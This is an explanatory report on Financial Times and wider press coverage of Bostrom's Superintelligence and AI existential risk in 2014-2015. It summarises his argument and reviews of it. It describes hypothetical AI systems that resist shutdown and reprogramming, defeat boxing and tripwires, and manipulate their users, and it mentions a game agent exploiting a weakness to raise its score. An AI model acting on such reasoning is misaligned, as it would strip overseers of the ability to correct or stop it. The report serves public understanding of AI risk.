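# The Financial Times on superintelligence and AI risk, 2014 to 2015

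## The argument about superintelligence and what the FT published on it

In 2014 and 2015 the mainstream press began to cover a possibility previously discussed mostly by specialists, that machines might one day outsmart and endanger humanity. Much of the discussion started from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in Britain on 3 July 2014. Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to human survival. The Financial Times (FT), a London business and finance daily, reviewed the book ten days later. In the same two years the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave public warnings, and a conference on making artificial intelligence safe was held in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

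Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term, and the argument depends on distinguishing three kinds. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess. General AI would handle the whole range of tasks a human mind can. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* measures it against an ordinary person who can drive a car, ski down a mountain and hold a conversation. Superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

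Only narrow AI was in practical use when the book appeared. In an interview that September, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) listed chess programs, search rankings, speech transcription and inventory management as examples, and noted that many such systems beat people at their one task. He added that experimental systems with fully general learning ability existed but ran far too slowly to be useful.

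Chess programs had already shown that a machine can excel at one task without general intelligence. In the late 1950s several experts thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect, since good play seemed to need abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's mind. As Bostrom recounts, a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor plays very strong chess without any of these, and can do nothing else.

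### Bostrom's argument in five steps

Bostrom makes his case over many chapters, which Paul Thorn, a philosopher in Düsseldorf, went through one by one in a scholarly review. The outline below draws on both texts. Some steps in the argument are empirical guesses about what engineers will achieve and how fast. Others are conceptual claims about what intelligence and goals are, and forecasts have no bearing on them.

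1. Machines may come to match people in general intelligence. This is an empirical guess, and guesses of this kind have a bad record. In the 1940s forecasters often put such machines about twenty years away, and Bostrom remarks that the expected date has since slipped by one year every year. Twenty years suits a forecaster, he suggests: it is close enough to attract attention, far enough off for unforeseen breakthroughs, and about as long as the rest of the forecaster's career. The failures show that the problem was harder than the pioneers supposed, which is not to say that it has no solution. When Bostrom and colleagues surveyed AI experts, the median answer gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century. He warned that it could come much sooner or much later.

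2. Machines at that level may then improve themselves quickly. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes, set out the reasoning in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in ability that would follow. Good's point about design is conceptual, but the speed of the rise is an empirical guess, because the point about design does not fix how much harder each further improvement becomes. Thorn mentions a route that needs no clever redesign at all, which is to run a human-level program on much faster hardware. He also explains why speed matters: a slow rise would give people time to shape the system's goals or to stop the project.

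3. A capable system can have almost any final goal. A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's name for this conceptual claim is the orthogonality thesis, and its upshot is that great intelligence does not bring wisdom or benevolence with it. If he is right, nobody can take comfort in the thought that a machine clever enough to outwit people would also see that it ought not to harm them. The thesis gives no odds, however. That a superintelligent system with a foolish goal is possible does not tell anyone how likely engineers are to build one.

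4. Most final goals make survival and resources useful. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with almost any final goal. Staying switched on is the usual example, and more computing power and more raw material help too. Given a system that plans ahead, this is a conceptual point about means and ends, and it requires no fear of death or appetite for power. Thorn states the condition behind it: the system must expect to be in a position to promote its goal later on. How far any real program would plan in this way is an empirical matter.

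5. A badly chosen goal could therefore be disastrous. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate people so that they could not switch it off, since a machine that is off makes no paperclips, and it might use the atoms in their bodies as material. The conclusion follows from the earlier steps only with one more empirical guess, that the system becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. Bostrom's term for this is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and resources large enough for world domination.

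The outcome in the last step is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The argument doesn't require the AI to be malicious. Bostrom thinks most final goals would lead to this outcome, but only if the agent is capable enough to achieve them in full, and much of the argument depends on that condition.

That leaves the control problem, which is how to ensure that a machine more capable than its makers does what they want. Bostrom divides the possible solutions into two kinds. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by "boxing" it (isolating it physically and from outside information) or by fitting tripwires that shut it down at signs of dangerous behaviour. Motivation selection tries to give it acceptable goals from the start. Thorn finds Bostrom convincing when he argues that capability control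 is weak on its own. This weakness follows from the earlier step about instrumental goals, because a system that can foresee an attempt to switch it off can also prepare for one.

Motivation selection is also difficult, because there is no agreed way to measure how well human interests are satisfied, let alone to write such a measure into a program. Bostrom considers an indirect method, in which the machine would work out what people would judge best if they were smarter and better informed. Thorn objects that a machine with the right goals could still do great harm if it were badly wrong about the world. Bostrom is fairly unconcerned about this. He assumes a machine that starts with a probability for every hypothesis and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. Under certain formal conditions, machines with modestly different starting probabilities converge on the same conclusions.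 Thorn replies that this leaves out a rule for what should count as evidence, and that the indirect method cannot work without one, since the machine would need sound beliefs to find out what people want.

Even so, Thorn accepts the main thesis, that AI presents a significant risk, because the argument does not depend on a high probability. Bostrom holds that with stakes this large, even a moderately small chance of an intelligence explosion would deserve serious study. Two years later, *Artificial intelligence*, an FT profile (Thornhill, 2016), quoted him making a similar point, that the same precautions make sense whether the risk is 1 per cent or 80 per cent. To answer him, a critic therefore has to do more than doubt the dates, and argue that the chance is negligible or that work done this early would be useless.

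Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, found that many prominent figures in AI held a similar view, considering his ideas implausible or a distraction from nearer problems. One leading researcher compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This objection applies to the empirical steps of the argument, not to the orthogonality thesis or the point about instrumental goals.

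### What AI could do in 2014, and who was paying for it

Everyday evidence supported the sceptics. Bostrom cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that AI had mastered most of what requires thinking but little of what people and animals do without thinking. Programs had beaten the best humans at chess, draughts, Othello and Scrabble. Automated border gates in Europe and Australia used face recognition, as did a US State Department system for processing visas, which held more than 75 million photographs. But robots could barely open doors, as Khatchadourian observed, and AI still lacked common sense and a full understanding of language. MIT Technology Review's round-up of 2014 reported major strides in machine learning but concluded that software close to human intelligence "remains far off".

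Forecasts could also underestimate the pace of progress. In 2014 the best programs for the board game Go played like very strong amateurs, and Bostrom estimated that at their current rate of improvement they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016.

DeepMind is also the simplest reason for a business newspaper to have cared. Google bought the London company in January 2014, as the London Review of Books (2016) noted, and press reports put the price at £400m. A month earlier DeepMind had shown an early version of its best-known work, a program that taught itself to play old Atari video games. A fuller version followed in February 2015. Its makers called it "baby steps" towards general AI, according to an article that Hot Air excerpted in *Will the machines ever rise up?* (2015). The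 article said the program learned games such as Breakout and Space Invaders and applied the skills to others, which slightly overstates what it did. The program used the same learning method for every game but learned each one from scratch, so the method was general but no single trained player was. It was still more general than a chess engine, which its designers had built around chess.

So a large listed company had paid a great deal for researchers whose stated aim was general AI and whose results so far were mainly in video games. By 2016, Thornhill reported, Facebook, Baidu, Microsoft and IBM were also investing heavily, and a specialist fresh from postdoctoral work could earn about $400,000 a year in Silicon Valley.

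IBM's Watson is an example of what AI ordinarily meant in the FT's business coverage. *IBM plans artificial intelligence push*, by Richard Waters (7 October 2014), reported that the company was about to open a New York base for Watson, which had beaten two human champions at the television quiz Jeopardy!, and was relying on it to help revive flagging growth. Commercial success had been slow to come. Stephen Gold, Watson's head of marketing, spoke of "significant revenues", but IBM gave no sales figures. Tim Tuttle, who ran the AI start-up Expect Labs, said progress was slow because experts had to customise the software for each use and train it on millions of documents in each new field. Gold answered that automation was already reducing this work, and that within a year companies would be writing applications in weeks or even days instead of months.

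The sharpest comment in the report came from Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research group with money from Paul Allen, one of Microsoft's two founders. "Watson won Jeopardy, but does it know it won," he asked, and he doubted that anyone would want it as a doctor. IBM's executives said they meant Watson to support human decision-makers, not replace them. Both sides were in effect describing narrow AI and disagreeing about how many customers could use it, so Waters had no reason to mention machines that surpass humans. Etzioni was skeptical about that subject too. Khatchadourian quotes him calling the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

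### The FT's pieces

The FT covered the long-run question in its book reviews. Clive Cookson, the paper's science editor, reviewed *Superintelligence* on 13 July 2014 and found it convincing, if opaque in places. The philosopher Stephen Cave also reviewed books on the subject for the paper. Two substantial pieces from 2016 belong to the same debate. Floridi (2016) set out to rebut Musk in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. Jem Eskenazi, a reader, pointed out in a letter responding to the piece that people can turn any innovation into a weapon. Thornhill's profile followed in July 2016, two years after the book. Much of the FT's archive is behind a paywall, though several of these articles are available in full elsewhere.

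| Date | Author | Title | Kind of piece | Text outside the paywall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2014 | Clive Cookson | *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies, by Nick Bostrom* | Book review | Excerpts |
| 7 October 2014 | Waters | *IBM plans artificial intelligence push* | News report | Full |
| 25 January 2016 | Floridi | *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* | Opinion | Full |
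| 14 July 2016 | Thornhill | *Artificial intelligence: can we control it?* | Profile and interview | Full |

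## FT reviews of Superintelligence and related books

Clive Cookson opened his review of 13 July 2014 with the poor record of AI forecasts, which always put thinking machines two decades away. Bostrom raises this record himself in his first chapter, though sceptics often hold it against him. He writes that technologies that will matter in five or ten years are mostly in limited use already, and that those that will reshape the world within fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes. A forecaster who predicts a technology in twenty years therefore doesn't have to point to an existing version of it.

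Bostrom was more cautious about dates than the experts he surveyed. Their median answers gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. He thought they gave too little probability to a late arrival. But he expected superintelligence to follow human-level machines sooner than they did. Some reviewers nonetheless thought he was predicting that AI was imminent. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom protested that he had no strong opinion on the timing. He was probably not responding to Cookson, whose review began with the failed forecasts.

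Cookson complained that the prose "sometimes veers into opaque language", which he blamed on the author's background in philosophy. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) found the book clearer than anything before it. The two reviewers were probably applying different standards. Brundage was comparing the book with conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books such as James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), while Cookson was writing for weekend newspaper readers.

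His verdict was still favourable. Bostrom had convinced him that the risk was large enough for society to start thinking now about how to give future machines positive human values. Bostrom calls this motivation selection, and it is difficult. When Alex, a magazine writer, interviewed him in 2014 and asked whether a short list of rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics might do, Bostrom said it was hopeless to write down everything people care about and how to trade one thing against another. Even a single rule is open to interpretation. A machine told to let no human come to harm might prevent all births, or keep everyone alive in a cocoon and feed them nutrients.

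### Which route would come first

Cookson divided AI research into approaches based on the brain and approaches based on computer science, and said that Bostrom does not judge which will succeed. Bostrom's second chapter covers more than these two approaches. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online summary of its first half, lists five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, better biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks or organisations of people. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in great detail and running a model built from the scan on a computer. Bostrom thought incremental progress could produce the necessary technologies by very roughly the middle of the century.

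Cookson's "brain-based" heading could cover two of Bostrom's ideas. One is emulation, which copies a particular brain. The other is what Bostrom calls neuromorphic AI, in which programmers borrow a few principles from the brain and ignore the biological details. The distinction matters because Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that work on emulation would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before anyone achieved even a crude emulation.

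Elsewhere in the same article he says that several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence and that "we don't know which of them will get there first", which is close to Cookson's reading. Brundage, however, takes the book to argue that AI is the most plausible route, ahead of enhancing human minds. A third reviewer, in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, narrowed Bostrom's routes to two main ones, emulation and machine AI.

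Cookson's statement therefore fairly describes the contest between brain-inspired and purely mathematical programming, which Bostrom left open, but it is misleading if it suggests that he ranked none of the approaches. Experts also disagreed. When Bostrom and a colleague asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46 per cent of respondents from conferences on general AI chose whole brain emulation, compared with none of the respondents from the hundred most-cited authors in the field.

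Bostrom hoped the mathematical approach would win, because it would force programmers to understand what they were building and might let them prove theorems about its behaviour. Neuromorphic AI and brute computing force could both succeed without that understanding. If Cookson's verdict about human values is right, the choice of approach is therefore part of the safety problem.

### A cake and the word "unfriendly"

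In a 2015 FT essay on several books about AI, Stephen Cave used the example of a Victoria sponge, a plain cake with a jam filling. The example illustrates instrumental goals well. A machine whose final goal is to bake Victoria sponges, and which can plan ahead, would have a reason to stay switched on even though survival isn't part of that goal, because it can't bake when it's off. Money would help it get the eggs, flour and oven it needs. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it to make scones, because it would then stop baking sponges.

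Brundage lists the instrumental goals that Bostrom expects a wide variety of systems to share: self-preservation, keeping the same final goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The list would be much the same if the machine's goal were to make paperclips or cure malaria instead of baking a sponge cake. How far the machine would go depends on how its makers word the goal. A machine with the goal of baking as many cakes as possible would never finish, while one with the goal of baking a single cake would have little reason to continue once it was certain it had done so.

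Nobody in the cake example intends harm. But Cave also claimed that funding from business and the military produces "unfriendly" AI, and here the word covers two different problems. An autonomous weapon that harms people is working as its builders intended. Brundage quotes an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong in which the builders want something good but specify it badly, so a machine instructed to keep people "safe and happy" might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

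Military funding directly explains the weapon but not the coffins, since a charity could give the same instruction. The two harms also need different remedies. A complete solution to the control problem would make an army's machine obey the army more reliably, which would not protect the people it is aimed at. If Cave's point is meant to cover both kinds of harm, it conflates them.

Bostrom told Thornhill in 2016 that less scrupulous researchers, rushing to reach human-level AI before their rivals, might ignore sensible safety mechanisms. Competition for profit or military advantage could so make accidents more likely, even if every funder had decent aims. He worried separately about deliberate misuse, such as lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance tools in the hands of dictators, so he doubted that publishing all AI research was wise.

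Bostrom describes the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, in which commercial software did damage that nobody intended. A mutual fund company used a program to sell a large number of stock-market futures. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of willing buyers. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. At the lowest point, the market had lost about a trillion dollars in value. An automatic circuit breaker then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

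Bostrom calls the episode a digression because the programs were neither intelligent nor sophisticated, but he concludes from it that a sensible-seeming instruction can have catastrophic results when a program keeps following it after the assumption behind it has failed. The profit motive explains why the programs were there, but the fault was in the assumption about volume, which a pension fund for nurses could also have made.

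### What the press got wrong

Brundage complained in 2015 that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's and his endorsers' ideas "abound in the media". He objected mainly to opinion pieces that try to debunk Elon Musk or Bill Gates by listing things AI cannot yet do. He argued that these articles miss the point because Bostrom's case allows that advanced AI may be decades away. If making advanced systems safe is hard enough, research on it is worth starting long before they exist.

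Brundage's two examples are articles in Gigaom and Business Insider. His complaint fits Floridi, who argued in the FT from the weakness of present machines, but that piece appeared months after Brundage's review. It does not fit Cookson, who concluded that the thinking should start now, or Cave's cake example, which is about what goals imply and would work equally well if capable machines were a century away.

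In *AI vs IQ*, a piece for the Literary Review, Cave admitted that he used to be sceptical about the "technological singularity", the idea that machines of unimaginable intelligence will begin a new phase of history. The quasi-religious awe surrounding it put him off. Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" for much the same reason, saying it has acquired an almost millenarian aura.

In May 2015, Ravi Mattu interviewed Bostrom on video for the FT at a Royal Society conference in London. According to the FT's description, reproduced in Global Macro Monitor's *AI and the future for humanity*, Bostrom tells Mattu that machines will one day be more intelligent than humans and that people must do more to address the risks. This is a fair summary of his view, but it omits a condition. In his own article, Bostrom's prediction assumes that science continues to progress and that no other catastrophe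 comes first.

John Thornhill's profile of July 2016 is fuller, but it contains two slips that Brundage might have added to his list. One is that Thornhill introduces the control problem by asking how to ensure that computers "do not acquire a mind of their own". Bostrom's fear is nearly the reverse. As Brundage explains it, a superintelligence would by default do what people asked, like a genie, and not what they wished they had asked. The cake machine could be dangerous simply by pursuing the goal its makers gave it, without having a mind of its own.

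The other slip is Thornhill's claim that a survey of top AI researchers by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. In Bostrom's book, those figures are Nilsson's own opinion, given in an interview, though Bostrom considered it fairly representative. The book reports the combined expert surveys separately, and they give a 50 per cent chance by 2040, ten years earlier than Nilsson's estimate.

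The profile describes Bostrom's attitude to AI accurately, and it would have been useful to readers who knew him only as a prophet of doom. He told Thornhill that it would be a tragedy if superintelligence were never developed, and that government regulation of it would be premature.

### How the sceptics argued

Thornhill also quotes a fellow academic at Oxford who had worked with Bostrom and did not want to criticise him publicly. This person said that runaway superintelligence "would not even be in the top 10" of existential threats and was a problem for the second half of the century. The remark about timing hardly contradicts Bostrom, who also wanted to give more weight to late arrival dates. If it is taken as a reason to wait, Brundage's objection that some research needs to start well in advance would also apply.

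The anonymous academic disagrees with Bostrom's institute, which put AI at the top of its list, but gives no reasons in the article, and readers can't judge the person's expertise. The ranking also depends heavily on what counts as existential. Bostrom told Alex that even a global nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could repopulate the earth, so it does not qualify by his standard. Superintelligence would rank lower on a list that included every enormous disaster.

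Thornhill answers the doubters with a story from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from the atom as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard worked out in principle how to do it. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is not evidence that a similar breakthrough in AI was near.

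Brundage's readers got named sceptics with reasons, and most of the reasons concern the speed of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as effort divided by difficulty:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes mainly from human developers, but after what Bostrom calls the crossover point, it comes mainly from the system itself. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in the same proportion, the two cancel out and growth is linear.

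Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that difficulty might rise much faster than that. He suggested that AI could hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, which might also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. The researcher Katja Grace questioned the numerator of the fraction. She found surprisingly little evidence that funding for a technology, a rough measure of effort, strongly affects how fast it improves.

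The economist Robin Hanson objected to the idea of a single winner. He thought intelligence was a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate modules, so there is no one place to improve it, and no single project could plausibly leave the rest of the world far behind. His objections concern whether a machine could become too powerful to stop, and they don't address Cave's cake example. Brundage thought the book had shown that the possibility deserved research, though it had not settled the matter. He was less impressed by its last chapters, which recommend speeding up safe technologies and slowing down dangerous ones without explaining which ones or how.

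### The book after a decade

In the April 2026 blog post *Book Review*, Eden checked several of Bostrom's predictions against events and judged many of them "spot on", including his forecast about Go. That is generous, because Bostrom had suggested machines would need about a decade and they took far less time. A better example is his prediction that investors would bid up the price of computing hardware as digital minds took over a growing share of it, which Eden thinks has happened.

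Eden also credits Bostrom with foreseeing that an AI that only answers questions could psychologically manipulate its users through subtle messages. He cites modern chatbots' tendency to flatter as evidence, though he attributes it to their makers and not to any motive in the machines. The resemblance is partial because Bostrom was describing an untrustworthy system with its own aims.

Eden counts Bostrom's view of language among the misses. Bostrom had written that a machine able to understand language as well as an adult would probably either already have general human-level intelligence or be a very short step from it. Eden replied that computers could now mostly interpret language but had not made the leap to general intelligence. Whether that counts as a miss depends on how long a "very short step" may take, which Bostrom did not specify.

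Cookson's call for early work on machine values was followed by more concrete work. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) recounts that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, after a period at Bostrom's institute, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Ough writes that every major large language model now relies on it. The method teaches a model what people approve of when they see an answer, which falls short of teaching it the values Cookson had in mind. The institute closed in April 2024 after nineteen years and, in its farewell statement, blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's philosophy faculty.

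## Musk's and Hawking's warnings, and the replies in the FT

On 3 August 2014, a month after *Superintelligence* came out in Britain, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In another tweet that day, which Pasick reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014), he hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought this increasingly probable. A boot loader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and is not needed after that.

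Musk said more on 24 October, when he answered an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He said that if he had to guess humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI. He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international. He then compared working on AI to summoning a demon, and said it "doesn't work out" for the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water.

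Fortune used Musk's demon comparison in its headline, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014), while Live Science's *Elon Musk* led with the existential threat. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on such risks, quoted his call for oversight, the one concrete measure he suggested, but titled its piece *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. Bostrom, whose book Musk was recommending, still thought government regulation premature two years later.

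Musk's demon only partly illustrates Bostrom's argument. The man with the pentagram relies on capability control, which fails because the demon is stronger than his precautions. But unlike Bostrom's paperclip machine, a demon intends harm from the start.

Three FT pieces on other subjects cited Musk's warnings. A December 2014 report on Stephen Hawking said that Musk and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel had warned against complacency about AI. Luciano Floridi quoted both the tweet and the MIT remark in January 2016, leaving out Musk's "probably" and "if I had to guess". John Thornhill quoted the tweet in July 2016. None of the three mentioned Musk's call for regulatory oversight.

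The FT's Richard Waters, who wrote the report on IBM's Watson, also wrote about the researchers behind the argument. His story covered, among others, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group working on the control problem. On 31 October MIRI (2014) told its readers that the story was "a good piece" and noted that the FT had put *Superintelligence* at the top of its summer science reading list.

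### Hawking's 18 years and 18 months

Hawking gave his warning while presenting a new communication system, built by Intel and the British start-up SwiftKey, that let him speak and write twice as fast as before. The system used statistics to predict his next words, which makes it a good example of narrow AI. He said he appreciated such benefits, but according to the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he also said that AI "could outsmart us all".

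His argument compared two speeds. Genetic engineering could improve the human race, he said, but people would wait about 18 years to see any benefit. Computers, by contrast, double their speed and memory every 18 months. He attributed this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The arithmetic is simple:

18 years ÷ 18 months = 216 ÷ 18 = 12 doublings

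2¹² = 4,096

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, computers would be about 4,000 times as fast after 18 years, when the first genetically improved people would begin to show any benefit. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Floridi, writing about Moore's law, put it at two years, which gives nine doublings in 18 years and a factor of only 512. Either increase is far larger than anything biology could achieve in that time. The comparison is uneven, though, because the 18 years is a delay before the first benefit, presumably the time a child takes to grow up, while the 18 months describes a rate of growth.

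Faster hardware does not show that machines will take over. A program that runs 4,096 times as fast still does the same job, and the extra speed may help it only a little. In chess, a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every line of play would need about 35 times the work to look one turn further ahead. With 4,096 times the speed, it could look only two turns further, since three would take nearly 43,000 times the work. Real chess programs would gain more because they skip most lines.

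Speed matters much more if somebody has already written a program with human-level general intelligence. If that program thought at a person's pace, hardware 4,096 times as fast would let it do a year's thinking in a little over two hours. Moore's law does not explain how anyone would write such a program.

Hawking also based his warning on self-improvement, telling the FT that AI could become "a real danger in the not-too-distant future" if it could design improvements to itself. In a BBC interview the same month, he said full AI would "redesign itself at an ever increasing rate" (quoted in University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence, *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry*, 2015).

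This changes the arithmetic. Suppose that a fixed team of engineers can double a machine's ability every 18 months, so that 12 doublings take 18 years. Now let the machine do the designing, and let it work twice as fast after each doubling. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next nine, and all 12 are over in about three years:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … ≈ 36 months

The three-year estimate is based on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Bostrom's formula for the rate of improvement implies that rising difficulty could cancel the gain. Hawking did not estimate how quickly the design problem gets harder.

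His contrast with biology is more convincing. *The Problem*, a later online essay on superintelligence, gives a more concrete version of it, pointing out that an AI can be given ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many processors, which is easier than widening the human birth canal. This is a good reason to doubt that machines would stop at the human level, but weaker evidence that they will reach it.

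The FT's opening sentence also combined Hawking's warning about AI with his separate call for colonies on other planets to escape a "near-certainty" of technological catastrophe. In the quotations further down, he calls a disaster to the planet a near-certainty over the next 1,000 or 10,000 years, and his examples are nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses. If near-certainty means 95 per cent, the risk is about 0.3 per cent a year over the shorter period and 0.03 per cent over the longer one. Colonies would help against a disaster confined to Earth, but they would offer little protection from a machine that could outsmart everyone, since it could presumably build spacecraft too.

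The report's best observation was that several Silicon Valley tycoons had warned about AI "even as many have piled more money into it". Musk and Thiel had both invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. Musk said in a television interview in June 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on the technology, not make a return. The investments suggest that both men expected AI to work, which makes it harder to dismiss their warnings as talk. They don't show that AI is dangerous, and money invested to watch a technology also speeds up its development. In 2015 both men backed OpenAI, which Thornhill described as a non-profit research company that would encourage its staff to publish their work.

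### Lunch with Demis Hassabis

In January 2015 Murad Ahmed, the FT's European technology correspondent, had lunch with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Before they ordered, Ahmed asked whether Hassabis's work would lead to human extinction. The interview, published as a *Lunch with the FT*, is the closest the paper came in these two years to putting Bostrom's question to somebody trying to build general AI.

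Hassabis saw nothing "non-computable" in the brain and did not deny that such a machine was possible. But he said the danger was "very, very far in the future" from DeepMind's work at the time, playing Pong on an Atari, and that for the moment such scenarios were "science fiction stories". He expected researchers to learn much more over the next four, five or ten years about what their systems do and "how to specify the right goals". That last phrase fairly describes motivation selection, so he was treating the central problem of Bostrom's book as unsolved, while saying that there was time to solve it.

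Ahmed then asked about a sentient robot army. This was an easier question, because Hassabis could answer that no part of his research programme was to "program consciousness", and Bostrom's argument doesn't require consciousness. Ahmed had a better example in a video of one of Hassabis's talks, in which a DeepMind program learns a boxing game, corners its opponent and keeps punching. The audience laughed when Hassabis explained that it "ruthlessly exploits the weakness in the system it has found". The program had learned what raised the score, without feeling anything about its opponent.

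Hassabis said he had pushed for safeguards before the sale to Google. DeepMind would stay in London and be "semi-autonomous", and an ethics board would govern the use of its technology and rule out any military uses. He was still interviewing philosophers and experts for the board and would not name them. The FT had reported a month earlier, in its article on Hawking, that Google "has established an ethics committee" to monitor DeepMind, but if Hassabis was right, the committee did not yet have all its members.

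Ahmed pointed out that Hassabis would ultimately report to Google's executives, and asked whether independence would have given him better control. Hassabis replied that he could not build AI and a multibillion-dollar company at the same time, and cared more about the research. His reply explains why he sold but doesn't address control.

DeepMind's ethics board remained obscure. In the Guardian article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, Hurn (2017) wrote that the public first learned of the board through a leak, and that senior people at DeepMind had since confirmed that it existed. Google set up a separate eight-member council for its AI work in 2019, but it lasted just over a week, as Piper reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

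Ahmed's doubt about who would be in charge was well placed, because the military exclusion depended on Google's agreement. The writer Smith notes that DeepMind had insisted at the sale that nobody should use its technology for military or surveillance purposes, but that Google's parent company, Alphabet, appears to have called off later attempts to formalise and extend the arrangement. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had tried and failed to win more autonomy. In February 2025 Google revised its published AI principles to remove a pledge not to build weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that introduced the new version.

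Hassabis has also changed his mind about timing. At a public event in Athens in September 2025, he said that general AI was "at least five to 10 years away" and still needed some big breakthroughs, according to Endeavor Greece's *Athens Innovation Summit 2025 Transcript* (2025). His estimates in 2026 were shorter, and the Chinese news report 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces them up to an October interview with the Wall Street Journal.

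| Date of statement | Hassabis's estimate for general AI | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | At least five to ten years | 2030 to 2035, or later | Endeavor Greece |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | About 2029 to 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | 澎湃新闻 |

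Bostrom had mocked forecasts of thinking machines because the predicted date moved back a year every year. In these forecasts, the earliest date instead came forward by more than a year in 13 months. If the latest estimate is right, general AI will arrive about 14 years after the lunch, sooner than most readers would have expected from "very, very far". Google gains from excitement about AI, so it is reasonable to discount the estimate somewhat, but it had the same interest in 2015, when Hassabis was playing the prospect down.

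Hassabis's tone has also changed. The headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* refers to a "precious window before AGI arrives" (artificial general intelligence, another name for general AI). He remains wary of hasty laws and told the Wall Street Journal that bad regulation is worse than none.

### Floridi's case against Musk

Floridi's reply to Musk appeared on 25 January 2016, just after the period this report covers. Hassabis had said the danger was remote. Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford like Bostrom, called anxieties about superintelligent machines "scientifically unjustified".

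Floridi starts by noting that IBM's chess machine Deep Blue and its quiz machine Watson are both versions of the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of what any computer can do. He says a Turing machine has no understanding, consciousness or intuition, and lacks even the intelligence of a mouse. But every ordinary computer program, including any written in future, is equivalent to some Turing machine. His premise would be just as true of a machine that outperformed people at everything, so it can't rule one out. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance and leaves open whether it has a mental life.

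Hawking had warned that full AI could end the human race. Floridi agrees, and adds that so could the arrival of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. The joke works only if the reader already believes that general AI is about as likely as the horsemen.

Floridi's argument about Moore's law is stronger. He disputes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that by 2045 AI would outstrip people's ability to understand and control it. Floridi objects that there is a physical limit to how many transistors fit on a chip, and that in any case the law describes computing power, not intelligence. He says his robot vacuum cleaner will clean better and better, but it "will never book a holiday for itself with my credit card". This answers the hardware half of Hawking's argument well, but it doesn't address the half about self-improvement, and Bostrom's case doesn't rest on Moore's law.

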